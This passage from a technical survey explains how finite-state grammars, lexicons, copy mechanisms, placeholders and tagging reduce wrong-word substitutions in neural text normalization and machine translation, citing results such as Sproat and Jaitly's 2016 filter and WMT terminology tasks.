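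Reducing false alarms on correct sentences from 1% to 0.1% would help just as much, but catching every error instead of 95% would hardly change the share of alarms that are real. Requiring two checks to agree can reduce false alarms further. If each check catches 95% of errors and flags 1% of correct sentences, and their mistakes are independent, about 47% of the sentences that both flag contain real errors, even when only one sentence in 10,000 has an error. But checks often fail on the same sentences. For example, a matching rule and a back-translation check could both flag a correct conversion from miles to kilometers.

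The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what happens after an alarm. A human reviewer who finds nothing wrong a hundred times in a row may stop looking carefully. A program can instead send every flagged sentence to a slower, more reliable system, so a false alarm uses only some extra computation.

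## Limiting the output with finite-state grammars

A finite-state grammar can keep the network from writing "three kilometers" for "3 cm". A developer lists the permitted readings of each expression in the grammar, and the network can choose only from that list. A check on finished output can flag the same error, but it doesn't supply the right reading.

The usual tool is a finite-state transducer, a set of states joined by arrows. Each arrow reads a piece of the input and writes a piece of the output, so every path from the start to an end state pairs an input with one permitted output. Kestrel's grammars are also finite-state, but they must produce the one reading that suits the sentence. A grammar that only limits a network's output can be much looser. Zhang and colleagues call this a covering grammar. For "3mA", it can permit both "three milliampere" and "three milliamperes", as long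 as it excludes "three million liters".

### Reading "2 kg" with a filter

Sproat and Jaitly added such a filter to their attention network in 2016. For "2 kg" it works like this:

1. Before the network writes anything, the program applies the transducer to the characters "2 kg". This gives the permitted readings, "two kilogram" and "two kilograms".
2. The program stores these readings as a lattice, a diagram in which readings share the parts they have in common. One arrow for "two" leads to a state with two more arrows, for "kilogram" and "kilograms".
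3. Each time the network is about to write a word, the program looks up which words can come next in the lattice. At first this is only "two", and then it is "kilogram" or "kilograms". Every other word gets an infinite cost, which rules it out however highly the network scores it.
4. The network's own scores decide among the words that are left.

Suppose that after "two" the network gives "kilometers" a probability of 0.55, "kilograms" 0.40 and "kilogram" 0.03. The filter changes the output from "two kilometers" to "two kilograms".

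The filter also has to accept unfinished readings, because after the first step the output is just "two". But then the network could stop there and leave out the unit, as it did when it read "£5" as "five". Sproat and Jaitly therefore gave a very large reward to any reading that reaches the end of the lattice, and this nearly always made the network finish.

If the transducer has no path for the input, the network's output is unconstrained. This is necessary for ordinary words, which the grammar doesn't cover. But the output is also unconstrained when a measure appears in a notation that the grammar's writers didn't anticipate.

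### The 2016 results

The English filter covered only measures and amounts of money. It had about 150 lines of rules, compared with nearly 10,000 for all of Kestrel's English grammars. Half of the filter's lines put currency expressions in spoken order, turning "£5" into "5£", and would work for any language. The rest consisted of about 450 unit and currency terms and a transducer for number names that a program had learned from a few hundred examples.

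Sproat and Jaitly tested the filter with a network trained on the smaller English dataset. They used three test sets: the ordinary test data, 1,000 sentences that each had a measure or an amount of money, and a similar set in which these expressions had never occurred in the training data.

| Test | Class | Items | Network alone | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | Measures | 142 | 0.972 | 0.993 |
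| Ordinary text | Money | 36 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Rich in measures and money | Measures | 979 | 0.979 | 0.991 |
| Rich in measures and money | Money | 312 | 0.965 | 0.971 |
| Unseen expressions | Measures | 863 | 0.961 | 0.979 |
| Unseen expressions | Money | 471 | 0.955 | 0.955 |

On the set rich in measures, the rise from 0.979 to 0.991 means errors fell from about 21 to 9. For "33 rpm", the filter changed the output from "thirty two revolutions per minute" to "thirty three revolutions per minute". For "11 billion AED" (United Arab Emirates dirhams), it changed "eleven billion danish" to "eleven billion dirhams".

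Most of the remaining errors on measures came from gaps in the grammar. It had no entry for the hectogram, so it didn't match "7000 hg". It also didn't match "30'" for thirty feet, or "600 billion kWh", because the rules for measures didn't allow a number word such as "billion". In a couple of cases the grammar was too loose and allowed "one grams" for "1 g", which the network then output, though this error doesn't mislead anyone.

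In a third kind of failure, the grammar matched the Indian rupee amount "Rs.149", but the output was still "six". Sproat and Jaitly think the network's search never produced a candidate with the right words, so the filter had nothing suitable to keep. They saw no remedy except to override the network one expression at a time.

### Why the Russian scores fell

In Russian, the filter seemed to reduce accuracy on unseen expressions, from 0.877 to 0.856 for measures and from 0.832 to 0.796 for money. Sproat and Jaitly checked the 50 readings that had supposedly got worse and found that the label was wrong in 34. In those cases, Kestrel had marked a valid measure as silent, the network had learned to do the same, and the filter made it read the measure aloud.

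In nearly all the others, the Wikipedia text had a grammatical mistake. One contributor, for example, had written "47 292 dollars" with the wrong ending on the Russian word for dollars. Kestrel's rules correct such endings, and the network had learned to do the same, but the filter permitted only the word as written. The listener hears the right amount with either ending, and Sproat and Jaitly argue that a speech synthesizer shouldn't correct its users' grammar.

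The filter clearly improved 67 readings. For example, the network alone read "10 kN" as "ten kiloliters", which the filter changed to "ten kilonewtons". Since the scores still fell, fewer than half of the 67 can have matched Kestrel's labels. Some may have had the right unit but a different ending from the label. The filter thus removed misleading errors and lost points mainly for readings that would not mislead a listener.

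### Learning number grammars

The number grammar in the 2016 filter came from Gorman and Sproat's method, which learns from about 300 examples and the value of each basic number word. The program works out the arithmetic that each number name expresses.

The French name for 97 is "quatre-vingt-dix-sept", literally "four twenty ten seven". From the digits, the program lists ways to build 97 out of smaller numbers, including 90 + 7, 80 + 10 + 7 and 4 × 20 + 10 + 7. From the words, it lists ways to combine 4, 20, 10 and 7 in that order:

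$$4 + 20 + 10 + 7 = 41, \qquad 4 + 20 + 10 \times 7 = 94, \qquad 4 \times 20 + 10 + 7 = 97$$

Only 4 × 20 + 10 + 7 is on both lists, so the program adds the rules behind it to the grammar.

Some number names fit two calculations. "Two hundred two" could be 2 × 100 + 2 or 2 + 100 × 2, since both equal 202. The program skips such examples and learns the rule from clearer ones, such as "three hundred two", which can only be 3 × 100 + 2 because 3 + 100 × 2 is 203.

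With so few examples, many combinations never occur, so the program can treat similar words as a group. If the examples include "thirteen thousand" and "fourteen million", the program also accepts "fourteen thousand", because 13 and 14 are both teens, and a thousand and a million are both powers of ten.

Besides Russian, Gorman and Sproat tested the method on English, Georgian and Khmer. It again got every value right, and its only mistakes in any language were a few wrong Russian endings. This is more reassuring than a perfect score from a neural network would be, because the grammar only produces names whose arithmetic gives the number in the input. If the values of the basic words are right, it can't read 9801 as 9701.

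### Learning to read dates

Zhang and colleagues extended the idea to dates, measures and other classes. Their examples came from the same data that they used to train their networks. Take "Jan 4, 1999", with the reading "January the fourth nineteen ninety nine". Hand-written rules first turn the date into a neutral form:

month: 1, day: 4, year: 1999

The program then matches each part of this form to the words, using small grammars for month names, counting numbers, ordinals and years. "January" matches month 1, "fourth" matches 4 as an ordinal, and "nineteen ninety nine" matches the year. Nothing in the written date corresponds to "the", so the program treats it as an insertion. Insertions carry a high penalty, so the program uses them only where no grammar fits.

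Finally, the program replaces the specific items with their classes:

MONTH + "the" + ORDINAL + YEAR

This pattern also covers 5 March 2012, which becomes "March the fifth twenty twelve". To avoid learning patterns from errors in the data, Zhang and colleagues kept only those that occurred at least 50 times.

A developer still has to supply the month names, the rules for the neutral form and, in English, a grammar for years, which people read differently from other numbers. Reordering is also difficult for this kind of grammar. To read 2000/05/06 as "May the sixth two thousand", the system would have to move the year after the month and day, which would require a separate path for each of thousands of possible years. Zhang and colleagues therefore left this reading out.

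They checked the learned grammars on about 10 million new tokens per language. The English grammar matched about 500,000 of them, and its permitted readings included the labelled one about 99% of the time. For Russian, the figures were 400,000 and 99.5%. The English grammar would rule out the labelled reading in the remaining 1% of its matches, about 5,000 tokens, although some of those labels may be wrong.

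### Why the softmax comes first

A program can rule out words before the softmax, which then divides all the probability among the permitted words. It can also rule them out after the softmax has been computed over the whole vocabulary, so that the permitted words keep their original probabilities. The 2016 filter ruled words out before the softmax, but Zhang and colleagues point out that this can distort the network's ranking.

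In their example, the grammar permits "123" to be read as either "one two three" or "one twenty three". The network gives each word sequence a probability of 0.4. It then gives the stop symbol, which ends the reading, a probability of 0.9 after "one twenty three" but only 0.5 after "one two three", where another digit might follow.

| | one two three | one twenty three |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 |
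| Constraint, then softmax | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 |
| Softmax, then constraint | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 |

Stopping is the only permitted choice after either sequence, so applying the constraint before the softmax gives it a probability of 1. Each sequence then gets half the total probability, and the network's preference for "one twenty three" is lost. Applying the softmax first keeps that preference.

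The problem arises because the network learned its probabilities without the grammar. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tried using the constraint during training, which makes it safe to apply the constraint before the softmax. However, this loses every training example whose labelled reading the grammar doesn't permit. On the large English test set from the Kaggle contest, overall accuracy was 99.17% without a grammar, 99.20% with the grammar in both training and use, and 99.22% with the grammar in use only. In Russian, training with the grammar lowered accuracy from 99.01% to 98.94%. They suspect that training with the grammar made the network overfit.

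Large language models can have the same problem when a program forces their output to follow a grammar. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives the example of a grammar for five-digit binary strings that permits only 00000 and the 16 strings that begin with 1. A model that assigns equal probability to all strings should produce each of these 17 with probability 1/17. But if the program only blocks forbidden digits at each step, the model starts with 0 half the time and must then continue with zeros, so 00000 has a probability of 1/2. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) shows more generally that blocking words step by step guarantees a permitted output but does not guarantee that the permitted outputs keep the relative probabilities the model gave them.

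Both papers deal with sampling, where a program picks each word at random and so must rescale the remaining probabilities at every step. Zhang and colleagues' system only searches for the most probable reading, so it can compare products of the original probabilities without rescaling. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model further with the constraint on, using reinforcement learning to reward good complete outputs.

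### Results on the Kaggle test

The grammar helped most with measures, raising accuracy on the English Kaggle test from 73.3% to 88.5%. The starting score was low because Kestrel had a new way of dividing measures into tokens. Accuracy on money rose from 89.8% to 92.4%, and on counting numbers from 98.8% to 99.1%.

Zhang and colleagues then looked at the cases where the grammar had changed the output and at least one of the two outputs was wrong. These are the error counts for English:

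| Class | Network alone | With grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Measures | 453 | 75 |
| Counting numbers | 49 | 15 |
| Dates | 24 | 4 |
| Money | 18 | 4 |
| Digit strings | 4 | 3 |
| Ordinals | 2 | 0 |

Many of the 75 errors on measures were singulars such as "forty five minute" for "45 minutes", where the network alone had produced "forty five millimeters". The only unrecoverable error was "four grams" for "4 kg", evidently because the program had learned a wrong rule, so a learned grammar can also introduce substitution errors.

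Some of the other errors were hardly errors. All four errors on money were like "sixty billion rupees", where the label specified Pakistani rupees. For 10000, the grammar permitted both "ten thousand" and "one o o o o", and the network output the second. That reading is awkward, but without the grammar the network had produced the wrong number, "one thousand".

These counts exclude errors that the two systems shared. The percentages imply that the test had about 2,500 measures, so the system with the grammar must have got nearly 290 of them wrong, about 210 in the same way as the network alone. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many of these shared errors would mislead a listener, so the count of one unrecoverable error covers only the cases that the grammar changed.

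The gains were smaller in Russian. Accuracy on measures rose from 89.9% to 90.1%, but accuracy on telephone numbers fell from 95.5% to 93.4%. Most of the remaining errors among the changed readings were wrong endings.

### The hand-checked test

Zhang and colleagues also tried the grammar on their human-corrected English sentences, about 540,000 tokens. It changed only 80 outputs, but every change corrected an unrecoverable error, such as reading 90 million euros as "ninety million dollars". The error rate barely reflects this improvement, since differences from the annotators' readings fell only from 4,410 to 4,330, or from 0.82% to 0.80%.

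Only 1,536 of the 4,330 differences were real errors, which gives the network an error rate of 0.28%, compared with an estimated 0.67% for Kestrel. Without the grammar, the network's rate would have been about 0.30%, so the grammar contributed little to its advantage over Kestrel in overall accuracy.

The grammar didn't cover the Roman numeral II or the word "but", so it didn't constrain the network, which could still read them as "the third" and "Sunday". A grammar for dates and measures can't prevent errors on ordinary words. Zhang and colleagues also keep a list of expressions with fixed readings, but someone has to notice an error before they can add the expression to the list.

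### Letting the grammar propose every reading

A safer design uses a network only to choose among outputs that a grammar generates. In *Shallow Fusion of Weighted Finite-State Transducer and Language Model for Text Normalization* (Bakhturina, Zhang and Ginsburg, 2022), a grammar lists all readings of an expression, and the language model BERT chooses the one that fits the sentence. For "1/4" in "The train leaves on 1/4", the grammar gives "January fourth", "one quarter" and "one divided by four", and BERT scores the sentence with each reading.

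Limiting the output changes the errors that occur when the grammar lacks a rule. The grammar of Bakhturina and colleagues had no rule for "75F", so their system read "Set the thermostat to 75F" as "seventy five F", which a listener can understand. An unconstrained network might have produced anything. The one they tested, by Lai and colleagues, gave a harmless "seventy five degrees", but it read 10001 as "one hundred thousand one".

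The table shows the percentage of sentences that each system got right.

| Test | Sentences | Grammar alone | Lai and colleagues' network | Grammar and language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous expressions | 231 | 68.8 | 55.4 | 94.4 |
| Google's Wikipedia data | 7,551 | 97.3 | 99.1 | 97.8 |
| Audiobook texts | 7,677 | 98.7 | 90.4 | 99.0 |

The network scored highest only on the Wikipedia data, which resembled its training data and was also labeled by Kestrel. Bakhturina and colleagues collected the ambiguous sentences themselves to show where context matters, so the language model would help less on ordinary text than the first row suggests. On the other two tests, it added half a percentage point or less to the grammar's score.

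The language model can still select the wrong reading. It sometimes chose "Henry three" over "Henry the third", probably because it was trained on ordinary text, where people write "Henry III". No grammar can prevent a wrong choice between permitted readings, such as reading the train's date, "1/4", as "one quarter", which would be correct in another context.

### The work of writing grammars

By 2016, Google's speech systems relied on hand-built number grammars for about 70 languages. According to Gorman and Sproat, a professional linguist could write one in a day for some languages but needed days or weeks for others. Such grammars commonly had errors that were hard to find, and Gorman and Sproat's learned models exposed several long-standing bugs in them.

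Sharing a grammar among languages can save work. Wu, Gorman and Sproat (2016), in *Minimally Supervised Written-to-Spoken Text Normalization*, wrote roughly 700 lines of rules that list the options found across languages. For "3:30 PM", the rules permit "PM" before or after the time. A new language then needs only a short word list and examples for learning its number names. The list had 75 entries for English and 220 for Russian, where many words have several forms. The full grammars used for comparison had about 2,500 lines for English and 4,100 for Russian.

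The shared grammar permits many readings that are wrong for a given language, so a separate model has to learn to rank the readings. When Wu and colleagues replaced the full grammar with the shared one and used the same kind of ranking model, the share of voice-search sentences with an error rose from 10.4% to 13.4% in English and from 19.9% to 24.5% in Russian.

Language models may now be able to do part of this work. In one version of their test with invented number systems, Li and Sproat told Claude Opus 4.8 to write a program for each system from a few dozen examples and then run it on 500 new numbers. It made almost no errors, and the apparent ones came from a bug in the researchers' hand-written grammar. The grammar should have treated only the multiplier 1 as a special case, but it did so for every multiplier beginning with the digit 1, such as 163. A developer can read and test a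 program like this before using it, which isn't possible with a network's weights.

### Models that produce sound

A filter needs output in words that can be matched to an input expression, so Zhang and colleagues designed their networks to handle one token at a time. They also trained a transformer on whole sentences, as in translation, but found it hard to tell which part of the input had led to a wrong word.

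A model that turns text directly into sound is even harder to constrain, because it never chooses from a list of words that a lattice could restrict. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues saw no remedy for such a model except to add training examples of the expressions it got wrong and hope that this would fix the errors.

Many current speech synthesizers work without most of the old hand-written rules. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026) explains that they learn to handle written expressions from recordings paired with text. Even a million hours of speech contains only about a billion sentences, far less text than language models learn from, so rare expressions will have few examples. Some synthesizers try to compensate by starting from a language model already trained on text.

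A developer can still normalize the text first and give the resulting words to the speech model. The grammar then controls the model's input but not the sound it produces. *EmergentTTS-Eval* (2025) tested this and found that simple normalizers sometimes made the speech worse. WeText, a rule-based normalizer, turned "$1,890.125375" into an amount ending in "point one dollars twenty five thousand three hundred and seventy five". Normalizing with the language model GPT-4.1-mini avoided many such problems, but not all.

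### A Khmer system from 2026

Developers still build systems from grammars alone. *Tha* (Yath, 2026) presents one for Khmer, the national language of Cambodia. The system converts written text into spoken form and back. Yath chose grammars because neural models still occasionally make unrecoverable errors. The system covers 17 classes of expression, including license plates and football formations, and takes about 3 milliseconds to normalize a typical sentence on a laptop.

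Khmer doesn't put spaces between words, so the system processes a whole line at once instead of one token at a time. It divides the line in the way that gives the lowest total weight. Each character of plain text has a weight of 1, while a date, price or other expression has a total weight of less than 1, however long it is. The chosen division therefore covers as much text as possible with as few expressions as possible. When the system converts writing to speech, digits can't count as plain text, which guarantees that it reads every digit.

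On 274 counting numbers from an older set of Google grammars, the system's readings all matched Google's except for one spelling of "seven". Yath also ran the system in the other direction on 2,906 sentences with numbers written as words. It changed 158 of them, and Yath judged 153 of the changes correct. Yath did not compare the system with a neural one, and no large independent test set for Khmer exists yet.

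One of the five errors is a substitution made without any neural network. The system wrote a weight of one hundred pounds as "£100" because Khmer uses the same word for the currency and the unit of weight. The system also reads 503.811 as 503,811 by default, because a dot before three digits usually marks thousands in Khmer. If the writer meant a decimal, the result is a thousand times too large.

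Errors like these come from particular rules or missing entries, so a developer can find and fix them. An early version of the system didn't recognize a common phonetic spelling of "seven", which in Khmer begins with the word for "five", so it converted "seventeen" to 15 followed by a stray syllable. After Yath added the spelling, the number of names the system converted correctly in Google's test of 265 number names rose from 228 to all 265.

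## Translation lexicons, copying and tagging

A developer can write a grammar for dates, prices and measures because each has a limited set of permitted readings, but nobody could list the permitted translations of every sentence. Other methods tie each piece of the output to a particular word in the input. This makes output words with no counterpart in the input, such as "Norway" in a translation of a sentence about Tunisia, much less likely or impossible.

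### Adding a lexicon to the scores

Arthur and colleagues added a lexicon to the English–Japanese network that had translated "Tunisia" as "Norway". The lexicon lists each source word's possible translations with their probabilities, much like the entry for "europa" in a phrase-based system. They built it with GIZA++, a program that matches words in sentences with words in their translations.

The network's attention weights show which source words it is using at each step. If $a_j$ is the weight on source word $f_j$, the lexicon's probability for an output word $e$ is

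$$p_{\text{lex}}(e) = \sum_j a_j\, p(e \mid f_j)$$

The network then adds the logarithm of this probability to the word's ordinary score $s_e$ before the softmax:

$$s'_e = s_e + \log\big(p_{\text{lex}}(e) + 0.001\big)$$

Without the small constant, any word missing from the lexicon would get a score of minus infinity and could never appear.

Suppose all the attention is on "Tunisia", and the lexicon gives the correct Japanese name a probability of 0.9 and the name for Norway zero. The softmax takes the exponential of each score, so adding a logarithm amounts to multiplying. The correct name gets a factor of 0.901 and the wrong one a factor of 0.001. Their odds therefore shift by

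$$\frac{0.9 + 0.001}{0 + 0.001} = 901$$

The network would write "Norway" only if its own scores made that name more than 901 times as likely as the right one.

The lexicon corrected "Norway" and the two other mistranslations that Arthur and colleagues show. The table gives the overall results, where rare words are again those that appeared fewer than eight times.

| Test | Sentences | BLEU, original | BLEU, with lexicon | Rare words produced, original | Rare words produced, with lexicon |
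|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel phrases | 508 | 48.3 | 49.7 | 17.4% | 50.0% |
| Wikipedia articles about Kyoto | 1,169 | 20.9 | 23.2 | 17.7% | 19.3% |

On travel phrases, the network produced nearly three times as many of the rare words (50.0%, up from 17.4%), but BLEU hardly changed. The travel test has only 508 short sentences, so the increase may depend on a few dozen words. On the Kyoto articles, BLEU rose more, but the network produced few additional rare words, so most of that improvement probably came from more common words.

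A lexicon learned from the training data is least useful for rare words, where it is most needed. GIZA++ makes mistakes with them, and about 13% of the source vocabulary ended up with no entry. Arthur and colleagues tried to fill these gaps from Eijiro, a large handmade dictionary, but the share of rare words produced fell below that of the learned lexicon alone, to 41.7% on travel phrases and 16.7% on the Kyoto articles. A dictionary doesn't give probabilities, so they had to treat all its translations of a word as equally likely.

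### When attention is on the wrong word

The lexicon helps only if the network attends to the right source word. If the attention is on "from" when the network should be translating "Tunisia", the lexicon favors neither country, and the choice depends on the network alone. The risk is greater when a sentence names two countries. In "She moved from Tunisia to Norway", misplaced attention could give "Norway" the 900-fold advantage where "Tunisia" belongs. The lexicon makes it hard to introduce a country that the source doesn't mention, but it can make swapping two countries in the source easier.

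Spreading attention over many words also weakens the lexicon's effect. Arthur and colleagues measured this spread as entropy. It averaged 3.81 bits in the original network, roughly equivalent to dividing attention evenly among 14 words, and 3.23 bits, or about nine words, in the network trained with the lexicon. If attention were split evenly among nine words, "Tunisia" would get a ninth of the weight, and its advantage over "Norway" would shrink from about 900 to about 100.

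Transformers compute many sets of attention weights at every step, so a developer would first have to find or train a set that reliably points to the word being translated.

### Copying words from the input

Some names and numbers should appear in the output exactly as they do in the input. A copy mechanism lets a network reproduce them directly. Arthur and colleagues point out that this works like a lexicon in which each word translates only to itself.

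See, Liu and Manning (2017), in *Get To The Point*, built such a network to summarize news articles. It computes two probabilities for each word and mixes them:

$$p(w) = g\, p_{\text{generate}}(w) + (1 - g)\, p_{\text{copy}}(w)$$

Here $p_{\text{generate}}$ comes from the usual softmax over the vocabulary, and $p_{\text{copy}}$ is the total attention on the places where the word occurs in the article. The network recalculates the weight $g$, between 0 and 1, at every step, so it can copy a name and then go back to generating words from the vocabulary.

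Suppose an article says that a musician left a band in 1970. The softmax gives "1980" a probability of 0.5 and "1970" 0.3, while 80% of the attention is on "1970" and "1980" doesn't occur in the article. With $g = 0.4$, "1970" gets 0.12 + 0.48 = 0.60 and "1980" gets 0.20, so the year is right. With $g = 0.9$, "1970" gets 0.35 and "1980" gets 0.45, so the year is wrong because the network gives too little weight to copying.

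On 11,490 test articles, copying raised the ROUGE-1 score, which measures how many words a summary shares with a human one, from 31.3 to 36.4. This is only weak evidence about wrong names or numbers. Using the first three sentences of each article as its summary scored 40.3, higher than any version of the network, so copied text scores well in general.

One of See and colleagues' examples shows both the benefit of copying and a typical failure. The article is about Muhammadu Buhari, who had just won Nigeria's presidential election. Without copying, the network couldn't write his name and wrote that the new president's administration was confident it could "destabilize nigeria's economy". With copying, it got the name right but wrote that Buhari planned to fight corruption "in the northeast part of nigeria". In the article, he wanted to curb violence in the northeast, so the network had joined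 real phrases it copied into a false statement.

*Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks to Efficiently Improve the Next Word* notes another limit.

The copying part, as that 2023 paper explains, can only raise the probability of words in the input, so it can't lower the probability of a wrong word that also occurs there. In "the price rose from 30 to 50", the network can copy both numbers and still put them in the wrong order.

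Copying also doesn't help when the output has to take a different form from the input. In a Japanese translation, "Tunisia" has to appear in Japanese script, and a speech synthesizer has to turn "kg" into "kilograms".

### Placeholders

A placeholder spares the model from translating a name. Before translation, a program replaces "Tunisia" with a marker such as "@country1" and stores the name. The model translates the marked sentence, and the program then replaces the marker with the country's Japanese name from a list. The model never receives the word "Tunisia", so it can't mistranslate it as "Norway".

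Researchers have used this technique on the same news articles, replacing each name with an identifier such as "@entity5". See and colleagues cite an earlier network that scored 35.5 on ROUGE-1 with these identifiers, about four points more than their own network scored without copying. The comparison is rough because the networks and the test texts differed. The version with identifiers doesn't seem to have been easier to summarize, though, since using the first three sentences of each article as the summary scored 39.2 on it and 40.3 on the ordinary text.

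The model can still put a placeholder in the wrong position. If the source becomes "the price rose from @1 to @2" and the translation swaps the two placeholders, the program will restore the prices in the wrong order, making the statement false.

Replacing an item with a placeholder also hides information needed for correct grammar. The Russian word for "kilometer" takes different forms after 1, 2 and 5, so a model that sees only "@1" may choose the wrong form. This error is usually acceptable because the distance stays correct.

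Arthur and colleagues used a related method for words outside their network's vocabulary. When the network produced an unknown-word marker, a program replaced it with the lexicon's best translation of the source word that received the most attention. Their marker had no stored value, so misplaced attention could make the program insert the wrong word.

### Tagging each spoken word

Speech recognizers often produce numbers as words, and another program then has to write "one hundred thousand dollars" as "$100,000". This is called inverse text normalization. A sequence-to-sequence model can do it, but Antonova, Bakhturina and Ginsburg (2022), in *Thutmose Tagger*, treated it as a labeling task. Their network, based on BERT, gives every spoken word one tag, which is a short piece of written text or an instruction to copy or delete the word:

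| Spoken word | one | hundred | thousand | dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | 1 | 00 | ,000 | $, to be moved to the front |

A simple program joins the pieces and moves the dollar sign. The English version has 2,127 tags for pieces of text, and the Russian version has 3,201. Antonova and colleagues created training examples by using GIZA++ to match the spoken and written forms in Google's Wikipedia data, then keeping only the most frequent pieces. Their method mostly requires both forms to be in the same order, so they dropped examples such as "the sixteenth of june two thousand four" written as 2004-06-16.

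The tagger was compared with Lai and colleagues' Duplex model, which normalizes text in both directions. Duplex first finds the expressions that need changing, then uses a sequence-to-sequence network to rewrite each one. The "hard" tests have at least 1,000 examples of each semiotic class.

| Test | Sentences correct, Duplex | Sentences correct, tagger | Sentences with a wrong digit, Duplex | Sentences with a wrong digit, tagger |
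|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, ordinary | 97.31% | 97.43% | 0.35% | 0.31% |
| English, hard | 85.34% | 85.17% | 3.12% | 3.13% |
| Russian, ordinary | 92.34% | 93.45% | 0.51% | 0.43% |
| Russian, hard | 81.02% | 84.03% | 3.24% | 3.08% |

The tagger produced almost as many wrong digits as Duplex. Its clearer lead in Russian came mostly from making fewer errors of other kinds. Antonova and colleagues mention that it was better at turning Russian spellings of foreign names back into Latin letters.

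They also checked Russian errors by hand. Of 17,242 expressions, Duplex got 45 unrecoverably wrong and the tagger 37, a difference that could be due to chance. On counting numbers, Duplex made 18 such errors and the tagger seven. On everything else, the tagger made 30 and Duplex 27.

The two systems' errors do look different. Duplex wrote the aircraft number "seven seven three" as 777, presumably because the Boeing 777 is better known, and turned 35 US cents into 35 dollars. The tagger got both right. But it wrote "twelve thousand seventy one" as 120071. Its training data had two ways of dividing up this number:

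| Number | twelve | thousand | seventy | one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,071 | 12 | , | 07 | 1 |
| 12071 | 12 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| Tagger's output, 120071 | 12 | 0 | 07 | 1 |

Each division is correct on its own, but the tagger took "0" for "thousand" from one and "07" for "seventy" from the other, which added a zero and made the number almost ten times too large.

The tagger also made a typical substitution error when it wrote "five million croatian kunas" as "5 million million czk", using the code for Czech korunas. The correct code, "hrk", was too rare to be among its tags. A restricted list of outputs can therefore cause a substitution if the correct item is missing and a related one is available.

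Tagging lets a developer see which piece of text came from which word. Antonova and colleagues could trace the extra zero to the inconsistent training examples, and the wrong currency partly to the missing tag. The same mistake in Duplex would be much harder to trace.

### Protecting the surrounding words in Mandarin

A network that rewrites a whole sentence can change words it should have copied. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *A Hybrid Text Normalization System Using Multi-Head Self-Attention for Mandarin*, saw a sequence-to-sequence model turn "Podnieks, Andrew 2000" into "Podncourt, Andrew Two Thousand". The model converted the number correctly but changed the surname.

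Their own system never lets a network write anything. It works in these steps:

1. Text-matching patterns find the expressions with digits or symbols. Rules handle fixed cases, such as the telephone number 911.
2. For each remaining expression, a network looks at a window of 30 characters and picks one of 36 patterns, such as a year, a percentage or a sports score.
3. A program rejects impossible choices, such as "10%" as a year, and passes those expressions to an older system made entirely of rules.
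4. A small program for the chosen pattern writes out the reading, and the system puts it back into the untouched sentence.

"Podnieks" can't change because it never goes through a step that writes text. The digits are also safe as long as the program for each pattern is correct. The network can still choose the wrong pattern, for example by classifying the score "1-3" as a range.

On 67,853 news sentences, the hybrid system got 88.6% completely right, compared with 86.7% for the rules alone. Most of the improvement came from ambiguous expressions with few helpful keywords nearby. Many of the network's errors were probably harmless, because it was weakest at choosing between *èr* and *liǎng*, which both mean "two", and between two pronunciations of "one". The test didn't include a sequence-to-sequence model, so it doesn't show how many substitution errors the design prevented.

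### Required terms

Professional translators often receive a glossary of the translations a client requires for certain terms. A decoder can enforce the glossary with constrained beam search, which groups partial translations by how many required terms they contain, keeps the best in each group, and accepts a finished translation only if it contains every required term.

This guarantees that the right term appears somewhere, but not that it appears in the right place. *Lingua Custodi's participation at the WMT 2025 Terminology shared task* (2025) adds that such methods require a lot of computation and sometimes lower translation quality, because they force the term in regardless of the effect on the rest of the sentence.

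Grammatical endings are a frequent problem because a glossary usually gives a term's basic form, such as the Turkish *tokalaşma* for "handshake", while a sentence may need *tokalaşmasını*. *It Takes Two* (2025) makes the same point about German and Russian. Even an unchanged term can affect the words around it. *TermJudge* gives the example of "la basalte alcalin", which has the correct French term for alkaline basalt but the wrong article.

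*Overview of the SIGTURK 2026 Shared Task* (Gebeşce, Safa and colleagues, 2026) describes one team's system that edited finished Turkish translations and treated glossary entries as hard constraints. A program checked that the output used at least half of the entries. The system scored 36.4 BLEU, while another team, which prompted a model to reason about which entries to apply, scored 58.3.

Gebeşce and colleagues conclude that hard constraints disrupt fluency, and they state that both teams used Llama 4 Scout. But they also describe the system with hard constraints as using Mistral Large for this task. A third team tried both models and scored 49.3 with Mistral Large and 62.5 with Llama 4 Scout, so the choice of model probably explains much of the gap between the first two teams. The system with hard constraints still scored 13 points below the third team's Mistral Large result, which supports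 a weaker version of the conclusion.

### Glossaries for language models

With a language model, a developer can put the glossary in the prompt, and the model can adjust the word endings itself, but it may ignore the glossary. Liao and Melero (2026), in *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task*, trace part of this problem to training examples in which the model would have produced the required term anyway. Such examples don't train it to use the glossary.

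One study trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter translation model on 76,000 terminology examples each. The version trained on examples where the model already got every required term right by default used 78.7% of the required terms in a test. The version trained on examples where it got at least one term wrong by default used 89.9%. Selecting hard examples would usually help less than this in practice, because a random sample, which already contained many of them, did only 1.3 points worse than the fully hard set.

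On single sentences, the best system in the 2025 test of the Conference on Machine Translation used 99.1% of the required terms. The system from *It Takes Two*, in which a language model edits the output of a specialized translation model, used 98.2%. In its description of the 2026 task, WMT (2026) calls performance on sentences nearly perfect but says translation of whole documents "leaves much to be desired".

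The 2026 test therefore used documents of about 2,000 words, with one glossary for the whole collection. These are some of the results, as the percentage of required terms used:

| | English to Polish | Spanish to Basque |
|---|---|---|
| Human translation | 93.6 | 99.1 |
| Agentic-OPUS | 95.4 | 96.0 |
| TaT | 97.2 | 91.7 |
| Liao and Melero's system | 93.2 | 95.2 |

These figures don't count substitution errors. The scoring compares basic forms, so a term with the wrong ending still counts as correct. A good synonym counts as a failure, just like the name of the wrong car part.

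The human translation scored below two of these systems in Polish, perhaps because people depart from a glossary when it makes a sentence absurd. Liao and Melero give the example of "both the boot lid and the trunk lid". The glossary has the same Polish term for both, so a translation that follows it names the same part twice. CometKiwi, the quality estimator, scored a version with a synonym 0.13 higher. It consistently gave higher scores to edits that removed required terms, so Liao and Melero accepted an edit only if it raised the CometKiwi score without reducing the number of required terms used.

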